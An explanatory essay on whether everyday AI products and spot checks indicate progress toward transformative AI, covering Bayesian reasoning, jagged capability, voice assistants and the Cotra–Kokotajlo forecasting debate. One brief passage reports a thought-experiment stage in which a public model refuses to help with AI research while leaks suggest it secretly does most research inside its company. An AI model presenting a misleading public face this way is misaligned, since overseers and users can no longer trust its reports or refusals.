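# Can everyday AI experiences and quick tests indicate progress toward transformative AI?

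## How an everyday observation can bear on transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree widely about when, if ever, it will arrive. People outside the field tend to judge by what they can see for themselves, such as a phone assistant that mishears a name, or a chatbot that writes a good letter and then fails a riddle. These observations are some evidence, but how strong they are depends on the steps that connect them to a change on that scale, and people who argue from them usually skip those steps.

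### What counts as transformative

The definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Besides the short version above he gave a longer one, which any of three things would satisfy:

- AI that could do, without human help, all the work of the scientists who develop some technology, where that technology goes on to drive a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
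- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives a transition of that size itself.

Karnofsky admitted that neither version strictly implies the other, but he thought anything that met the long version would quite likely meet the short one too.

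It is easy to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar and usually means something much smaller. In his chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than the changes associated with the Black Death, both world wars and the later "industrial revolutions".

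In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish three levels of impact. "Narrowly transformative" AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is the level Karnofsky had in mind. An AI that mattered as much as electricity would therefore fall short of his definition, and a smart speaker that understood every request would fall much further short.

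Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a different idea. Karnofsky took its definition from Wikipedia, which describes a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* defines AGI by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effects on the world. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since Karnofsky's longer definition of transformative AI also lists abilities, but a system could be one without being the other. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress enormously while being useless at half of what an office worker does. A fully general machine that cost far more to run than the people it could replace would be AGI but might change rather little.

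### Two inferences

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The public usually uses AI models through products, which combine a model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In a spot check, someone tries one or a few prompts of their own choosing on such a product and judges the answers by eye. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run in the same way on every model.

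Anyone who argues from an everyday observation that transformative AI is approaching makes two inferences, often without separating them. They infer what frontier models can do from what a product did, and then infer how near transformative change is from what those models can do.

The simplest reason an everyday product may not show what frontier AI can do is that it may not contain a frontier model, which is a possibility with Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT's voice mode. Even if it does contain one, the result can depend on how the request is worded. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, pointed out that a model will often fail at a task and then do it correctly after a slight rewording. His clearest example was the instruction to "think step by step", which alone made models of that period good at whole categories of mathematics problems that they otherwise got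 wrong. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show an ability that it has. Although that particular trick belongs to 2023, a tester today still sees only what one request brought out, and the model may be able to do more.

Bowman also cautioned that even a consistent failure by one model is far from enough to show that no other model can do the task. He added that a single success is weak evidence of a general skill, because the model may have memorised that example or someone may have picked it from among many failures. He did not dismiss negative results, since careful researchers had found real and systematic weaknesses, for instance in handling negation. But he thought positive results on well-designed measures were much more reliable than negative ones. A spot check is not a well-designed measure, so a success on one gains little of that reliability.

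Even people who agree about what the models can do disagree about whether those capabilities mean transformative AI is near. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods, the applications people build on them, and adoption move on different timescales, and that transformative effects will take decades. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a piece in Narayanan's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, gives two precedents. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and the public is only now noticing them.

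If that is right, transformative change is a long way off even with a spectacular model. But Karnofsky's definition allows for a faster route. AI that could do the work of scientists might start the transition from a few laboratories, and then how quickly households and firms adopt new products would matter much less. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone left open whether radical change would follow smaller, visible changes or come without them as warning signs. If it can come without them, disappointing AI on a phone is compatible with almost any timeline.

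### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing a belief in the light of evidence. Its odds form is the convenient one here. Let "near" mean that transformative AI arrives within, say, ten years, and "far" that it does not. Then:

> odds of near to far, after the observation = odds of near to far, before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if transformative AI is near, divided by its probability if transformative AI is far off. If the ratio is 1, the observation should not change how likely we think either possibility is. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more our belief should change.

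Here is an example with invented numbers. An assistant fails at some request. Suppose that such a failure has probability 0.6 if frontier models are capable of this sort of task (products lag, wording matters) and 0.9 if they are not. Suppose also that frontier models are capable with probability 0.9 if transformative AI is near and 0.6 if it is far. Then:

> probability of the failure if near = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63
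>
> probability of the failure if far = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

The likelihood ratio is 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875. Someone who gave "near" a 30% chance began with odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 0.875 gives odds of 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%. The failure was evidence against "near", as the disappointed user thought, but it lowered the probability by only about three percentage points.

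The dilution comes from having two uncertain steps in a row. If the user could learn for certain that frontier models were incapable of the task, the ratio would be 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and the 30% would drop to about 10%. Under these assumptions, no number of failures can push the belief lower than that, because failures can at most establish that frontier models are incapable. Similarly, successes can't raise it above 39%, because they can at most establish that frontier models are capable. In practice, repeated failures add less evidence than their number suggests, since ten failures of one product on one evening probably share a cause.

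The calculation also assumes that a product's failure bears on transformative AI only through what it reveals about frontier models. Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor could object that if a company has a capable model and still ships a poor assistant, that is some evidence that turning methods into products takes a long time, and on their view how long this takes is most of what matters. The objection seems fair, and it would make the failure somewhat stronger evidence for "far". But the user would then be reasoning about how slowly companies turn models into products, and could no longer cite the failure as proof that AI is stupid.

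### A level is not a rate

A spot check shows whether one product did one task on one date. "AI has stalled" and "AI is racing ahead" are claims about the rate of progress, and measuring a rate requires giving the same test on at least two dates. Comparing last year's riddle with this year's drawing doesn't measure it, because nobody knows how much harder one is than the other. Repeating a test on the same smart speaker every year tracks that product, while repeating it on the best model available each year tracks the frontier.

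A pass-or-fail question is also a poor measure of pace because it can register progress only once, when the model goes from failing to passing. A user who repeats the question will conclude before then that there is no progress, and afterwards that it all came at once. Bowman reproduced an analysis of 202 tasks from BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tests for language models. It found that overall performance rose with scale, while performance on individual tasks improved gradually, jumped, stayed level or got worse. He wrote that a model often fails consistently at a task that a successor trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale does well. A user who happens to pick a task where performance is flat, or just about to jump, will get a misleading idea of overall progress.

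*AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) gives an example of what repeating a test can reveal. SimpleBench is a benchmark of common-sense questions, such as how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan after three minutes. Advanced high-school students score about 75%. OpenAI's o1 model scored about half that, even though it could do graduate-level mathematics. About a year and a half later, the first models had roughly reached the human level. A user who tried the ice-cube question only once, at either date, would not have seen this improvement. Kirgis warns that developers can optimise models for a test in ways that don't carry over to other tasks, so the rise in scores may overstate the general improvement.

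His own work with colleagues at Princeton also shows that some aspects of performance can improve faster than others. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, newer models were far more accurate than older ones but hardly more consistent from one attempt to the next. This makes a single spot check less reliable, because the same prompt may get a different answer a minute later. Two research groups try to track AI progress systematically over time, METR with its time horizon and Epoch with its capabilities index.

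### Jagged capability and Moravec's paradox

People often judge each other by spot checks, and this works reasonably well. For example, someone who can integrate a function can almost certainly compare two decimals. The same habit misleads people about AI because AI capability is jagged, meaning that AI is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find easier.

In *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traced the use of "jagged" to describe AI. In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed the term "jagged intelligence" for the strange fact that the best language models could solve complex math problems but make mistakes about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, a management scholar, replied that he and his co-authors had already written about a "jagged technological frontier" in a September 2023 paper. Karpathy acknowledged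 that he might have come across it.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of GPT-4 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks inside the frontier, meaning those within GPT-4's capabilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. On a task outside the frontier, their answers were correct 19 percentage points less often. Tasks on either side can look about equally hard, so success on one task is a poor guide to success on another.

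The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar, older observation about machines in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is now called Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described how researchers in the early 1970s attached cameras and arms to programs that reasoned about as well as college freshmen. The best of the resulting robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 a computer could play chess at grandmaster level, but a machine to find and move the actual pieces would have been complex and unreliable. Moravec argued that people see and move superbly without noticing because those abilities have been under selection for hundreds of millions of years,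 and that they are rather bad at abstract thought because it has been under selection for perhaps less than a hundred thousand.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, added that the pattern surprises people because strong evolutionary selection for an ability leaves little variation between individuals, and people call a task easy when nobody is much better at it than others. He drew a forecast from this, which he called speculative, that AI will automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research, including AI research, before plumbing or surgery. If so, we should expect homes to lack laundry-folding robots shortly before transformative AI as well as long before it.

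Narayanan rejects the paradox. He writes in AI as Normal Technology that nobody has tested it, and that it persists because researchers overlook two large classes of task, those that are easy for both people and machines and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. When these tasks are left out, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines will look inversely related whether or not they are. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning solved object recognition around 2012.

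The selection argument seems right insofar as it rules out using the paradox as a law of forecasting, including in Erdil's forecast. One of Narayanan's examples suggests that AI abilities are even less orderly than he allows. He lists tic-tac-toe among the tasks that are easy for everyone, but Kirgis relays a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out how to play it on a shared online whiteboard, by sending commands to the whiteboard's software, and then lost. Moravec would have counted both tic-tac-toe and comparing decimals as clearly easy for machines, so his evolutionary explanation can't account for these failures either.

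Interpreting an everyday observation correctly requires only the weaker claim that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Erdil and Narayanan more or less agree on this claim, and it affects the earlier calculation. Suppose capable models also tend to fumble the kind of request that the assistant fumbled, so that the probability of failure if frontier models are generally capable is 0.85 rather than 0.6. The likelihood ratio then rises from 0.875 to about 0.98, and the 30% belief stays at 30% after rounding.

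## Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT's voice mode

People have used voice assistants longer than any other AI product, but for most of their history these assistants contained nothing close to a frontier model. Their failures were therefore weaker evidence of what AI couldn't do than the failures of almost any other AI product. That evidence became somewhat stronger during 2026, when Apple and OpenAI both replaced the models behind their assistants.

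### From 2011 to late 2026

Apple launched Siri with the iPhone 4S in 2011. A TechRadar reviewer remembered asking it for random facts, jokes and the weather, then giving it up when the novelty wore off (*I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android*). When Siri couldn't handle a request, it typically replied "Here's what I found on the web", which became a running joke, according to Financial Express' *I tried the new Siri AI on my iPhone and MacBook* (2026).

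Amazon's Alexa and Google's Assistant brought the same kind of product into homes on smart speakers. Gizmodo's *AI Assistants Are Just Alexa All Over Again* reported that in 2025 Amazon upgraded Alexa to Alexa+, which uses generative AI, and Google made its Assistant more conversational with its Gemini models. Media Confidential's *Consumer Uses Of Digital Assistants Remains Unchanged* (2025) noted that the upgrades had also reduced functionality in some areas, so an owner could reasonably have concluded that AI was getting worse.

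Apple took longer. At its 2024 developer conference, it promised a Siri that could draw on the user's own data and act inside apps. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* describes the 2026 software as fulfilling that promise. According to News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026), Apple and its competitor Google announced a multi-year agreement in January 2026 to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini. Apple presented the result, Siri AI, on 8 June and released it with iOS 27 in the autumn, at first with a waitlist.

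The new Siri can find a door code that a friend texted, work out from an email when a hotel booking stops being refundable, translate a menu on the screen, or move a meeting. Reviewers mostly liked it. Christoffel (2026) was won over after a month with the test version, as described in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* was less enthusiastic, finding that Siri had substantially caught up with its rivals but had fewer remarkable features than the reviewer had hoped for. The first test version still misheard some non-American accents and would not answer questions about physical activity, even though it had access to the Health app.

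Someone who judged AI by Siri alone would have seen very little progress for about fifteen years and then an enormous jump in one autumn, but AI research did not progress that way. 9to5Mac's *Siri will continue to be incompetent … until it very suddenly isn’t* predicted that the jump would come in one or two years. Its columnist had just watched Anthropic's Claude review a property lease better than he could. The jump came within months because capable models already existed and Apple only had to add one to Siri.

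### Why a device can lag the frontier

The older assistants turned speech into text, matched it to a fixed set of requests such as "set a timer", and picked out details such as the number of minutes. If nothing matched, they ran a web search. Engineers could add commands, but progress in language models didn't improve a system that didn't use one. The old design was also hard to give up because it did a few things quickly and reliably. The Financial Express reviewer found that Siri still set alarms instantly on the device, while he had to wait for Gemini on Android phones.

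A phone can run only a fairly small model, and larger ones need a data centre. Apple sends each Siri request to one of several models, some on the device and some in the cloud, and does not show the user which one answered. TechRadar's reviewer, who was used to choosing between versions of Gemini, at first distrusted Siri for this reason but later enjoyed not having to choose. Hiding the choice may be good design, but it makes Siri a poor way to judge AI, because two questions asked a minute apart may go to models of very different ability.

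Speech also limits how long a model can think, because people expect a reply within about a second. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI prepares a large model before the user has asked anything, and how it adjusted the model's reasoning effort and output length to get useful results sooner. The voice model can keep talking for a moment while the larger model works, but it can't cover an arbitrarily long wait. Frontier models often do their best work on hard problems by reasoning for many minutes, so a conversation at normal speed elicits their abilities only weakly.

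Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that using a model by voice is typically more expensive than using it by text, and that OpenAI extended its new voice models to free users only once running costs had fallen far enough. OpenAI charges some business customers $0.05 a minute for voice. It also says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice or dictation. If each of them used ten minutes of voice a week at that price, the total would be $75 million a week. The ten minutes are an assumption, and the price OpenAI charges is not the same as its costs, but it's easy to see why a company would give free users a smaller model.

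Other obstacles have little to do with intelligence. A model may understand "move my 2pm meeting" and still fail because it has no access to the calendar. Siri can act inside another company's app only if that company has added support for it. ChatGPT's voice mode could not use plugins for email, calendars or Slack until September 2026. *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in three ways* (Hall, 2026) called this a big disconnect for users.

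Privacy also restricts the design. Apple and Google said in their joint statement that Apple's AI features would keep running on Apple devices and Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. That rules out the simplest way to build a clever assistant, which is to send all of someone's messages and photos to the largest model available. Instead, the phone indexes its contents itself, which Engadget's reviewer warned can take several days.

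Finally, mistakes do more harm in a product that many people use. If one conversation in a thousand goes wrong and 150 million people each have one a week, 150,000 people are affected every week. A programmer can test bad code and throw it away, but a user can't take back a message the assistant has sent to their employer. OpenAI therefore requires voice mode users to approve certain actions on the screen rather than by speaking. Companies have even more reason to be cautious with agents that shop and book for users.

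### What people ask their assistants to do

The polling firm YouGov reported in *Americans use digital assistants mainly for weather, music and timers* that 59% use assistants to check the weather, 51% to play music, 47% to look up quick answers and 40% to set timers or alarms. Only 19% use them to control devices at home, 14% to shop and 9% to launch actions in other companies' services. YouGov took the figures from its Profiles database and published them without a sample size or survey dates.

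YouGov's figures can't show whether the AI upgrades changed how people use voice assistants, though Gizmodo presented them as evidence that people had barely changed what they did. The figures were public by August 2025, when Alexa+ was only months old and Apple had not yet upgraded Siri. YouGov also reported a single snapshot, with no earlier round to compare it with. Gizmodo also wrote that 42% of people see no need for an assistant, but YouGov's figure is 42% of people who don't use one.

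More importantly, the survey measures how people use assistants, not what the assistants can do. Someone who only asks for the weather won't find out whether the assistant could have planned a trip. Among people who used assistants, the most common complaint was that the assistant didn't understand the request (27%), well ahead of inaccuracy (12%) and "not as smart as I expected" (10%). When asked what they wanted next, as many chose better understanding of accents and speech as chose answers to more complex questions (30% each).

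Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI adoption to take decades, could fairly cite these habits as support for their view. But people might keep using a speaker for timers because they do their harder work with a different AI, and then the survey would miss most of the change.

### A 2024 model in a 2026 app

In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people assumed. He wrote that it feels as though the AI you can talk to should be the smartest one. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, voice mode answered April 2024. Willison concluded that the model dated from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

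A model's answers about its own training are not very reliable, and Willison's question was itself a spot check. Better evidence comes from OpenAI. The company removed GPT-4o from typed chats in February 2026, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explained that voice used "a similar base model" and would not change. For several months, then, someone could type a question to GPT-5.4 and, in the same app, speak the same question to a model related to the withdrawn GPT-4o.

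The way OpenAI built voice mode helps to explain this. The original version, later called Standard, chained three models, one to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. This was slow and lost information such as tone of voice, but OpenAI could use a current language model to write the replies. Advanced Voice Mode, which followed in 2024, handled sound within a single model. It was quicker and more natural, but presumably OpenAI could not make it smarter without building a new audio model. In *Concern*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a heavy user complained that Standard had given accurate GPT-5 answers, while Advanced sounded more human but was shallow and often wrong. This is only one person's experience, but it is what we would expect from the design.

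The possibility of an old model weakens the evidence from a failure considerably. With the invented numbers used earlier, a failed request had a likelihood ratio of 0.875. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the assistant runs on an old model, which fails at this request nine times in ten whatever frontier models can do, and that the earlier numbers apply otherwise:

> probability of the failure if near = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.846
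>
> probability of the failure if far = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.864

The ratio is now about 0.98, so someone who gave "near" a 30% chance should lower it to 29.6%. A user who knows for certain that the model is old should not change their estimate at all. A success, however, is informative even if the model is old, because newer models can usually do what older ones can. It sets a rough minimum for what frontier models can do, though researchers often knew about that minimum already.

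### Karpathy's two groups

The post that prompted Willison came from Andrej Karpathy, who had proposed the term "jagged intelligence". Karpathy argued that people disagree about AI partly because they have used different AI. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises his two groups. The first tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode and judged AI by its silly mistakes, including those in viral videos, such as one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The second pays for the latest models and uses them in harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex, mostly for programming, mathematics or research. Karpathy thought both groups were reporting accurately, because voice mode would fumble "the dumbest questions" while Codex worked for an hour and coherently restructured an entire code base.

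The model's age and price explain some of this gap. Karpathy attributed the rest to the domain, for two reasons. First, coding suits reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This works best when a computer can do the scoring. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but nobody has an equally easy and reliable way to score an essay. Second, businesses pay a lot for coding, so the laboratories put most of their effort there.

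YouGov's brand surveys offer some support for the idea of two groups. The *US AI Brand Rankings Report 2026* (2026) found that 7.1% of American knowledge workers preferred Claude, against 1.9% of frontline and operational workers, while 4.8% of knowledge workers preferred Siri, against 10.3% of frontline and operational workers. The *UK AI Brand Rankings Report 2026* (2026) found that 14.4% of British frontline workers preferred Alexa, against 6.4% of knowledge workers. These figures measure preference, not use, but they suggest that an office worker and a delivery driver may well have different products in mind when they talk about AI.

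Karpathy's point about old models is hard to dispute, since OpenAI confirmed the main fact. His technical explanation is less complete, because many of the questions that voice mode got wrong have a definite right answer that a computer could check. The lack of a scoring method therefore can't be the only reason for the failures, and the model's age and low commercial priority seem to explain more of them. This matters for forecasting because laboratories can fix the problem when they decide to if they neglected everyday questions for lack of money in them, but it could last much longer if nobody knows how to score good judgement. The Decoder noted that nothing concrete had yet come of rumours in 2025 about a "universal verifier" at OpenAI, which would extend this kind of training to every domain.

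What these experiences indicate also depends on which route to transformative AI someone has in mind. AI that does the work of scientists depends heavily on the domains where Karpathy saw the fastest progress, while AI that does most people's jobs needs the other domains as well. A programmer who has just watched Codex work for an hour can therefore overestimate how close AI is to doing most people's jobs, and someone laughing at voice mode can underestimate how close it is to doing the work of scientists.

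### What changed when OpenAI replaced the model

OpenAI has since updated voice mode. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 8 July 2026) announced a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time and passes harder questions to a frontier model in the background, at first GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported large gains over Advanced Voice Mode on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, and on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, called the new model very impressive. He had mostly stopped using the old one because it was too weak to help much with brainstorming.

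The larger change is that OpenAI can now replace the background model without rebuilding the voice. According to *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026), the Hungarian edition of OpenAI's release notes, voice mode could use GPT-6 Astra by 9 September, less than a week after OpenAI began releasing that model. Voice mode's lag had shrunk from about two years to a few days. Someone who gave it the same riddle in April and in September might have seen a large improvement, but most of it would have come from two years of earlier progress reaching voice mode all at once.

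Even so, a failure in late 2026 does not necessarily mean that a frontier model failed. The voice model selects which questions to pass to a stronger model, and a trick question may never get that far because it is designed to look easy. Access also still differs by tier. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, free users get limited access to a smaller voice model, while Plus subscribers get three hours a day with the full one. In November OpenAI announced that it would retire the Advanced and Standard modes on 11 December, but Infobae's *OpenAI anunció el fin de los modos de voz Advanced y Standard* (2026) reported that live video and screen sharing will keep using the Advanced technology until GPT-Live can handle them. Someone who points a phone camera at a broken tap and asks for advice is therefore still testing the older system.

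### Reliability among ordinary users

However, there is a good argument that everyday use of voice assistants is informative. Household assistants have to handle accents, traffic noise, children talking over each other and people who change their mind mid-sentence, while laboratory tests use clean, typed questions. If AI is going to change the world, it will have to work under such conditions, and millions of people who were not chosen for their skill at writing prompts test smart speakers this way every day.

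Before launch, Uberti and Malkani's team at OpenAI sent a small but growing share of real voice sessions to the new system as well as the old one, while users heard only the old one. Long conversations strained memory, ordinary disconnections exposed errors in how sessions ended, and one component became overloaded sooner than load tests had predicted. Many of these problems had rarely appeared in short tests because they depended on time and accumulated state. Willison, who had early access, found that the model kept interrupting him to laugh at things that weren't jokes, a fault that could not have been predicted from a high GPQA score.

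The argument shows that devices reveal something real, but one person's bad experience with a speaker is weak evidence of it, and surveys are better. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reported figures that YouGov collected between March and July 2026. Claude had a net satisfaction score of 56.2 and Gemini 46.5, with Alexa in the middle of the top ten and Siri near the bottom. Nearly all of that period was before the public could try the new Siri. If YouGov repeats the survey with the same method, the change in Siri's score will give some idea of how much of a frontier model's ability reaches ordinary users.

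How much this reliability matters for transformative AI again depends on the route. Many of the faults above concern hearing, turn-taking and network connections. An AI that designs laboratory experiments needs none of these, but one that replaces most workers at roughly human cost needs many of them. It also needs consistency from one attempt to the next, which Kirgis and his colleagues found was improving slowly. If assistants built on frontier models still misunderstood a quarter of their users several years from now, that would be a reason to think the second route will take a long time. Siri's failures before 2026 don't support that conclusion, because it didn't use a frontier model.

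## Assistants that shop and book: the Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreement

A product that nobody has got to work is harder to explain away than the old Siri, because any company with a frontier model was free to try building it. Around January 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo argued about one such product, an assistant that shops and books for its user, in comments on *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong in which the two of them and Erdil had compared forecasts. Both are well known for forecasting AI. Cotra had funded AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, and Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI.

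### Two forecasts that missed in opposite directions

At the time of the dialogue, AI agents (models that take many steps on their own, such as browsing or running code) were starting to complete tasks that take a person a few minutes. Cotra had just invited researchers to build harder tests, and the ones she funded used tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She guessed that agents would take two to three years to saturate these tests, or score so high that the tests no longer distinguished between the best models. A year later, agents seemed likely to take about half that time, one to one and a half years.

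She had also expected a product that booked flights, reserved restaurant tables and bought simple goods well enough that she would use it. She thought it would arrive together with agents that could do half-hour coding tasks, and before agents could do tasks of an hour or more. Instead, agents seemed to be doing programming tasks of several hours and were still useless to her. She noted that she had once again overestimated how much non-programmers would get out of AI.

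Another commenter doubted that coding agents had come so far. A government evaluation had tested models on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, and they failed all ten attempts at almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes. Someone replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and that an ordinary professional would probably need much longer. The size of Cotra's surprise therefore depends partly on whose times are used to measure the length of a task.

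Overall, Cotra's timelines became substantially shorter, and the missing assistant only kept them from shortening further. She wrote that if she had seen both the assistant and the fast benchmark progress, her forecast would have matched that of Kokotajlo, whose median year for AGI was 2027.

### What each of them expected

Cotra thought that most people have an unspoken model in which a technology becomes slightly useful to them, then more useful, then very useful, long before it is powerful enough to kill them. She wrote that AI was following that path for programmers but not for a lot of other people. Someone who holds this model and hears that superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, will arrive by 2027 should expect a working personal assistant by 2024, and should count it against the forecast when none appears. Cotra placed herself halfway between these people and Kokotajlo,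 who she said hardly believed the model at all.

Kokotajlo agreed that this was reasonable, but replied that he had never expected such assistants to work by 2024. He pointed to *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of the future he had published in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In the story's 2022, people dream of an assistant that can take the instruction "Buy me a USB stick", compare prices and reviews, and make the purchase. In 2023 everyone says assistants are just around the corner, but most of the apps don't work. A few more work in 2024, but the hype fades because AI still can't be relied on to do most tasks acceptably. Assistants don't work for serious economic tasks until 2026.

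The story supports his account of what he had believed, and he wrote it more than three years before the argument, so he could not have tailored it to fit. He added that he had expected widely useful assistants to arrive a year or two before superintelligence, because a company with two years' experience of running a popular assistant should be able to build a version that dramatically speeds up its own research.

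### The same absence, weighed twice

Both of them accepted that the assistant was missing. They disagreed about how surprising this would be if superintelligence were close, which depends on the order in which they expected the two technologies to arrive. Let "near" mean superintelligence by the end of 2027, and start again from a 30% belief in it. Suppose that the absence of a working assistant in 2024 has probability 0.9 if superintelligence is far off. These numbers are invented, as are the two values for "near":

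> assistants should come well before superintelligence: absence has probability 0.3 if near, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33, and belief falls from 30% to 12.5%
>
> assistants may come only shortly before it: absence has probability 0.85 if near, the ratio is 0.85 / 0.9 = 0.94, and belief falls from 30% to about 29%

For someone in the middle, like Cotra, a value of 0.6 would give 22%. The disappointed user in the first case and the unmoved one in the second both reasoned correctly from what they expected, so they can't resolve their disagreement by repeating that the assistant doesn't work. They would have to argue about why one technology should come before the other.

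If "near" meant within ten years, the absence of such assistants would also count for less, even given Cotra's expectations, because superintelligence in 2033 would leave plenty of time for the assistants to come first.

Kokotajlo can consistently treat the absence of AI assistants as weak evidence about how near AGI is and their arrival as strong evidence. For example, if early assistants have a probability of 0.15 when AGI is near and 0.04 when it is far, seeing them multiplies the odds that AGI is near by 3.75, while not seeing them multiplies those odds by only 0.89. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario as a thought experiment, and all three forecasters gave their probability of AGI by 2027 at each stage. At the fourth stage, set in late 2025, millions of people hand over their passwords and let an AI help with shopping and life admin. Reaching that stage would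 have raised Kokotajlo's probability from 70% to 90%, Cotra's from 50% to 75% and Erdil's from 15% to 30%. Kokotajlo would have updated the most, since his odds would have risen by a factor of about 3.9, compared with 3 for Cotra and 2.4 for Erdil. The stage also included a claimed doubling of researchers' productivity, which presumably accounts for part of these increases.

### How research could come before shopping

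Kokotajlo has to explain why AI that can't reliably buy a plane ticket might still automate AI research. The most convincing explanation is that mistakes do less harm in programming. Suppose an agent needs ten steps for a task and gets each step right 95% of the time. If any wrong step spoils the result and the errors are independent, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A programmer can let it try three times and run automatic tests on each attempt, which raises the chance that at least one is right to about 94%, but a traveller can't sensibly buy three sets of flights and keep the right one.

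Some evidence suggests that AI can complete much longer tasks when the work is easy to check. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), the length of task that AI completes half the time is around 20 times greater for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than for tasks from the research group METR. Its author had expected a factor of about 4.

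The companies' priorities support the same conclusion. Kokotajlo told the columnist Douthat that AI companies were focusing hard on automating coding before other jobs. They would be the first to benefit, since software engineering is a large part of building AI. Progress would then go roughly as follows, with no customers needed at any step: coding agents take over more of the engineering inside a laboratory, the laboratory runs more experiments, and the experiments produce better models, which do still more of the research.

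*AI 2027*, a later scenario with Kokotajlo as lead author, describes this split. In mid-2025, companies advertise personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them regularly. Meanwhile, specialised coding and research agents begin to transform their professions "out of public focus". The public might miss the later steps too. In the fifth stage of the 2023 thought experiment, the model available to customers refuses to help with AI research, but leaks suggest the same model is doing most of the research inside the company.

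Cotra had accepted much of this before the argument began. In 2023 she said that the first AI to replace an OpenAI engineer would probably have instincts for coding, as a grizzly bear has instincts for catching salmon, without being generally intelligent. If so, there is no strong reason to expect it to be good at booking restaurants. This view is somewhat at odds with her forecast that shopping would come first, and it may explain why the lack of a shopping assistant only partly changed her mind.

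### Whether unreliability delays both

The usual objection is that laboratories won't trust an agent with their research for the same reason that people won't trust one with a credit card. Cotra had heard this from many sceptics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, whose newsletter was then called AI Snake Oil. She had been dismissive, but by January 2025 it matched her own experience. She still used a search engine far more than language models because the models made too much up. The objection could also explain why some of her friends got more out of coding agents than large AI companies did. One commenter who used agents heavily had said that the companies didn't want to be as reckless as he was in letting agents run freely on his own machines.

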